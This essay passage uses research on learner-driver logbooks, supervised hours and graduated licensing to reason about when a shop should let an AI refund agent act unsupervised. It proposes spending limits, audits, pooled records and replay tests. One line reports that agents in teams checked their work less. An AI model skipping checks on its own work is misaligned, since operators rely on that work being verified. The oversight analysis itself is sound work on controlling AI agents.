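False entries would matter less if the hours made no difference to safety. Foss and colleagues studied fatal crashes across the United States from 1986 to 2007 and found no relationship between the number of hours a state required and the rate at which its 16- and 17-year-old drivers were involved in fatal crashes.

Minnesota offered a cleaner test because it introduced an hours requirement in January 1999 without changing the rest of its licensing system. New drivers had to complete 30 supervised hours as learners and 10 more in the intermediate stage. Foss and colleagues detected no effect on fatal and serious-injury crashes among 16- or 17-year-olds.

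Their interviews suggest why. Only 32 per cent of the 510 parents of newly licensed teenagers they interviewed in Maryland, Minnesota, Ohio, South Carolina and Washington knew how many hours their state required, and 13 per cent knew how many of those had to be at night. When callers posing as parents or teenagers phoned the licensing offices, no official outside Maryland mentioned the required hours without prompting. Many families also practise more than they have to. In an earlier survey in Michigan, parents reported an average of 75 hours where the state required 50.

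A rule can't change much if parents don't know about it or already exceed it. Minnesota's result is therefore evidence against the rule as the state ran it, but only weak evidence about the effect of practice itself. Maryland, which hands out a log with the learner's permit and collects it at the end, did better at making the rule known. About half of Maryland parents knew the required number of hours and 91 per cent used a log, but these figures don't measure whether the entries were true.

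North Carolina shows how hard it is to judge a law requiring driving logs by comparing crashes before and after it. The state once required a 12-month learner stage but no set number of practice hours. One study that Foss and colleagues cite estimated that teenagers there still drove about 50 hours in the first four months. North Carolina has since made a log compulsory. If most learners were already practising that much, the law may have added more record-keeping than practice. Crash rates also change with the economy and car safety, so a fall after the law would not show that logging caused it.

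Studies disagree about whether more practice reduces crashes. When Sweden lowered the minimum age for learners from 17½ to 16, those who started early averaged 117 hours of practice and had a 40 per cent lower crash rate once licensed. But they chose to start early and may have been more careful people. A study of 900 American teenagers found no link between reported practice and later crashes.

The most detailed evidence so far comes from filming teenage drivers in Virginia. Once they drove alone, those with more supervised practice had 12 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 hours, compared with 17 for those with less. Virginia Tech calls this the first statistically significant evidence that more practice in the learner stage can reduce such events.

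The finding is still a correlation, because the study didn't assign its 82 participants to practise more or less. Parents who find 50 hours for practice may also set stricter rules afterwards. Car sharing may be an example, since teenagers in the study who shared a family car took fewer risks than those who had their own. If families with a shared car also practised more, some of the apparent benefit of practice could come from sharing the car. But the practice hours came from camera recordings, so false logs can't have distorted the comparison.

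Queensland's logs do contain self-reported hours, but learners who reported more hours did not have fewer crashes. Newstead and colleagues suggest that nervous or less able learners may log more practice. A bigger difficulty is that the hours cluster just above 100, which left little variation to study. When everyone barely meets a requirement, the record can't be used to tell them apart. The shop's rule has a milder form of this problem. Every agent it promotes has between zero and four corrections in 200 refunds, and differences that small could easily be chance.

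Newstead and colleagues also compared four Australian states with different requirements. For each state, they divided the serious crash rate of provisional drivers by that of fully licensed drivers.

| State | Supervised hours required | Provisional drivers' serious crash rate, as a multiple of the rate for full licences |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 50 | 6.5 |
| Queensland | 100 | 3.6 |
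| Victoria | 120 | 1.5 |
| New South Wales | 120 | 1.4 |

The study's method could have produced some of this pattern. The researchers knew which licence the drivers in crashes held only in Queensland. For the other states, they estimated it from the drivers' ages, using Queensland's mix of licences at each age. Suppose that 80 of every 100 19-year-olds who crash in Queensland have a provisional licence, but only 40 of every 100 do in Western Australia because drivers there move on to a full licence sooner. The method would still attribute 80 of every 100 crashes at that age to Western Australia's provisional drivers, doubling their apparent crash rate. The four states also differ in other rules, such as Victoria's minimum age of 18 for driving alone. I wouldn't rely on this table to choose a number of hours.

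### Who supervised, and how

The evidence for professional instruction is somewhat better than the evidence for hours alone. Queensland learners who had used a professional instructor had 23 per cent lower odds of a crash in their first six months of driving alone, with a plausible range of 9 to 35 per cent. The benefit faded after those six months, and families who pay for lessons may differ in other ways. But the result fits Queensland's decision to count an hour with a professional as three hours.

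Queensland weighted entries by the supervisor's occupation. The shop could also weight its entries, using the share of planted errors that each supervisor catches.

Queensland also offers parents an online course in supervising. Newstead and colleagues couldn't tell whether it helped, because the state had not recorded who completed it and could not link the parents to the learners they supervised. The shop would have the same problem if it stored its supervisors' test results without recording which refunds each supervisor had reviewed.

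Logged hours also show little about the driving. Klauer and colleagues found that teenagers braked hard significantly more often on unfamiliar routes, and concluded that learners need more practice on such routes and at night. Fifty hours of driving to school may prepare a learner well for that route but not for others. Similarly, if the shop's agent earned its promotion in a quiet February, its record may contain hardly any of the late deliveries and duplicate orders that occur before Christmas.

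The electronic logbook may have prevented some crashes. After Queensland introduced it, the odds of a crash in the first six months of driving alone fell by 13 per cent, allowing for changes among older drivers. But the plausible range runs from almost no reduction to 25 per cent, the estimated odds of a severe crash did not change, and serious traffic offences became more likely. If the logbook did prevent crashes, nobody knows whether that was because it made hours harder to invent or because it prompted families to practise more.

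### Why crashes jump when the supervisor gets out

Learners rarely crash. Klauer and colleagues note that the risk rises sharply once they start driving alone and stays high for several months. The MAIC-QUT Road Safety Research Collaboration's *Final Report BTC Evaluation* (2025) places the peak in crash risk for new provisional drivers in the first month. In Queensland, provisional drivers have about eight times as many injury crashes per licence as learners do.

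Some of that difference comes from more driving. The teenagers in Virginia covered nearly 110,000 miles as learners and 380,000 in their first year of independent driving, roughly three times as far each month. If Queensland's drivers are similar, distance leaves much of the eightfold difference unexplained. New drivers also go to places their parents would have avoided, drive late at night, and may take risks they wouldn't take with a parent watching.

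The remaining reason is that the adult prevents crashes. He calls out when a cyclist appears, tells the learner to brake, or grabs the wheel. If a learner makes dangerous mistakes at a rate *m* and the adult stops a share *s* of them from causing harm, then:

harmful mistakes under supervision = *m* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a learner makes 20 dangerous mistakes per 1,000 hours of driving and the supervising adult stops 90 per cent of them, leaving two. If practice then halves her mistakes to ten and she starts driving alone, no one is there to stop any of them. The rate of unstopped mistakes rises fivefold, from two to ten per 1,000 hours, even though she is driving better.

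A crash-free learner period is therefore evidence about the learner and the supervising adult together. The better the adult is at preventing crashes, the less a crash-free record shows about the learner. The number of times the adult had to intervene would show much more, but the logbook data that Newstead and colleagues describe don't include it. They cover duration, distance, time of day and whether the supervisor was a professional, so an hour in which the adult grabbed the wheel twice counts the same as an uneventful one.

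The shop's record is better in this respect because the software logs every rejection and correction. But a manager who looks only at complaints could still make the same mistake as a parent who counts only crashes. When he forecasts the agent's work after promotion, he should include the errors the supervisor stopped and expect bad payments to rise on the first day.

### The restricted middle stage

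Graduated licensing accounts for this jump with a middle stage that keeps new drivers away from the most dangerous trips while they gain experience alone. In Queensland, P1 drivers face limits on alcohol, phone use, high-powered cars and carrying passengers at night for at least a year. American states that restrict night driving have started the restriction at times ranging from 10 p.m. or earlier to 1 a.m., and some have allowed no teenage passengers at first.

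In *Review of Queensland's Learner Driver Program*, Oxley, McDonald and colleagues (2025) found research supporting limits on night driving and passengers, minimum learner periods and required hours. They caution that governments usually introduce these rules together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. For example, an earlier American study found 18 per cent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers in states that combined a learner period of several months with at least 30 required hours, but it did not report how much the hours contributed.

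Foss and colleagues found no detectable effect when they isolated the hours requirement. The case for limits on night driving and passengers is stronger, because they work without a truthful log. A ban on driving after midnight prevents the trip whether the driver practised for 100 hours or 17. These limits are also easier to enforce, because a police officer can see four teenagers in a car at one in the morning but can't tell whether a parent rounded up the hours in the log.

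People do break such rules. Half of the provisional drivers in Scott-Parker's research admitted speeding by 10 to 20 kilometres an hour at least occasionally, and a quarter of the men said they actively avoided the police. An operator can enforce an AI agent's limits much more strictly. If the payment system blocks refunds above £30, the agent cannot issue a larger one, however it interprets its instructions.

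The shop's original rule has no middle stage. The shop could add one by letting the agent pay only refunds under £30 for the first month, for products it handled under supervision and while someone who can stop it is at work. Larger refunds would still wait for approval. An auditor would recheck a large sample of the small ones, because the manager's forecast is most likely to prove wrong in the agent's first weeks alone. In the middle phase of Utah's pilots, physicians review every prescription afterwards. That reveals errors, but it doesn't keep the agent away from the riskiest cases the way a night limit does for a driver.

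The closest counterpart to passenger limits for AI agents may be a rule that a newly promoted agent works alone at first, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams checked their work less.

Queensland's data also give reason for caution about lifting the limits. Newstead and colleagues report that crash risk was generally highest in the first year of P2, when drivers have more freedom and at least a year's experience driving alone. This may partly reflect how risk was measured, because the researchers followed P1 drivers for six months at a time and P2 drivers for a year. Their statistical models, however, compare each group with older drivers over equal periods. Before the electronic logbook, the odds of a crash were 1.83 times those of older drivers in the first half-year of P1, 1.88 times in the second and 1.76 times in the first year of P2, so the relative odds were only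 slightly lower in P2.

Driving within limits may not prepare a driver for driving outside them. The shop should therefore treat raising the limit from £30 to £100 as another promotion that needs its own evidence and a larger audit sample at the start.

### Where an AI agent differs from a learner driver

A driving licence lets one person drive one car at a time, but an operator can run a thousand copies of a promoted agent at once, and the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same agent, each handles 300 small refunds a week, and an unusual kind of order causes one refund in 1,000 to go wrong. A single shop would see this error about once every three weeks, and there is an 82 per cent chance that it would not appear in the shop's 200 supervised refunds. Across all the shops, the agent would get about 300 refunds wrong each week.

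Copying also makes more evidence available. If the shops pooled their records, they would have 200,000 supervised refunds and about 200 examples of the error, enough to find it even if the supervisors missed most of them. Learner drivers can't pool their practice because one teenager's 50 hours reveal little about how another drives. Pooling would work for the shops only if they used the same version of the agent with similar instructions, and if someone had measured how many errors their supervisors caught.

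An operator can also replay old cases, whereas a driving examiner can't put a learner back in the same encounter with a cyclist at a junction. The shop could run a new version of its agent on 3,000 past refunds with payments switched off. It would need correct answers to compare with the results, and these should come from blind re-reviews. If it used the supervisor's original decisions instead, a version that repeated every error she had missed would get a perfect score, and one that corrected them would score lower. A replay is also limited to what customers wrote at the time. If the new version asks for a second photograph, the shop can't know what the customer would have sent.

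Drivers change slowly and mostly for the better. *Factors Influencing Learner Permit Duration* points out that a longer learner period may not lead to more practice, but it does at least produce older and more mature drivers. An agent gains nothing from waiting, and its behavior may change overnight when its supplier installs a new model, so old entries need an expiry rule.

Licensing authorities count hours because nobody can write down every decision a learner makes. The shop's software can record every refund the agent proposes, so the shop has no reason to use supervised hours as a substitute for results. But even complete records of the agent don't show whether its supervisor was paying attention. Similarly, a camera can show that a father was in the car for 50 hours, but he may have spent 20 of them looking at his phone.

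Driver licensing has another safeguard that the shop's rule lacks. In Queensland, a full logbook only entitles a learner to take the driving test, which neither she nor her parents mark. A false log may get an unprepared learner to the test, but she still has to pass. The shop promotes its agent on the supervisor's entries alone, but it could also test the agent on invented cases like those AWS uses. Short tests have limits, since even new drivers who crash in their first month of driving alone have passed one.

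Police also usually learn of serious crashes, whatever the logbook contains, which is how Foss and colleagues could find that Minnesota's rule had made no detectable difference. The shop has no such outside record of overpaid refunds, so it could follow a useless promotion rule for years without finding out unless it kept auditing the refunds the agent makes alone.
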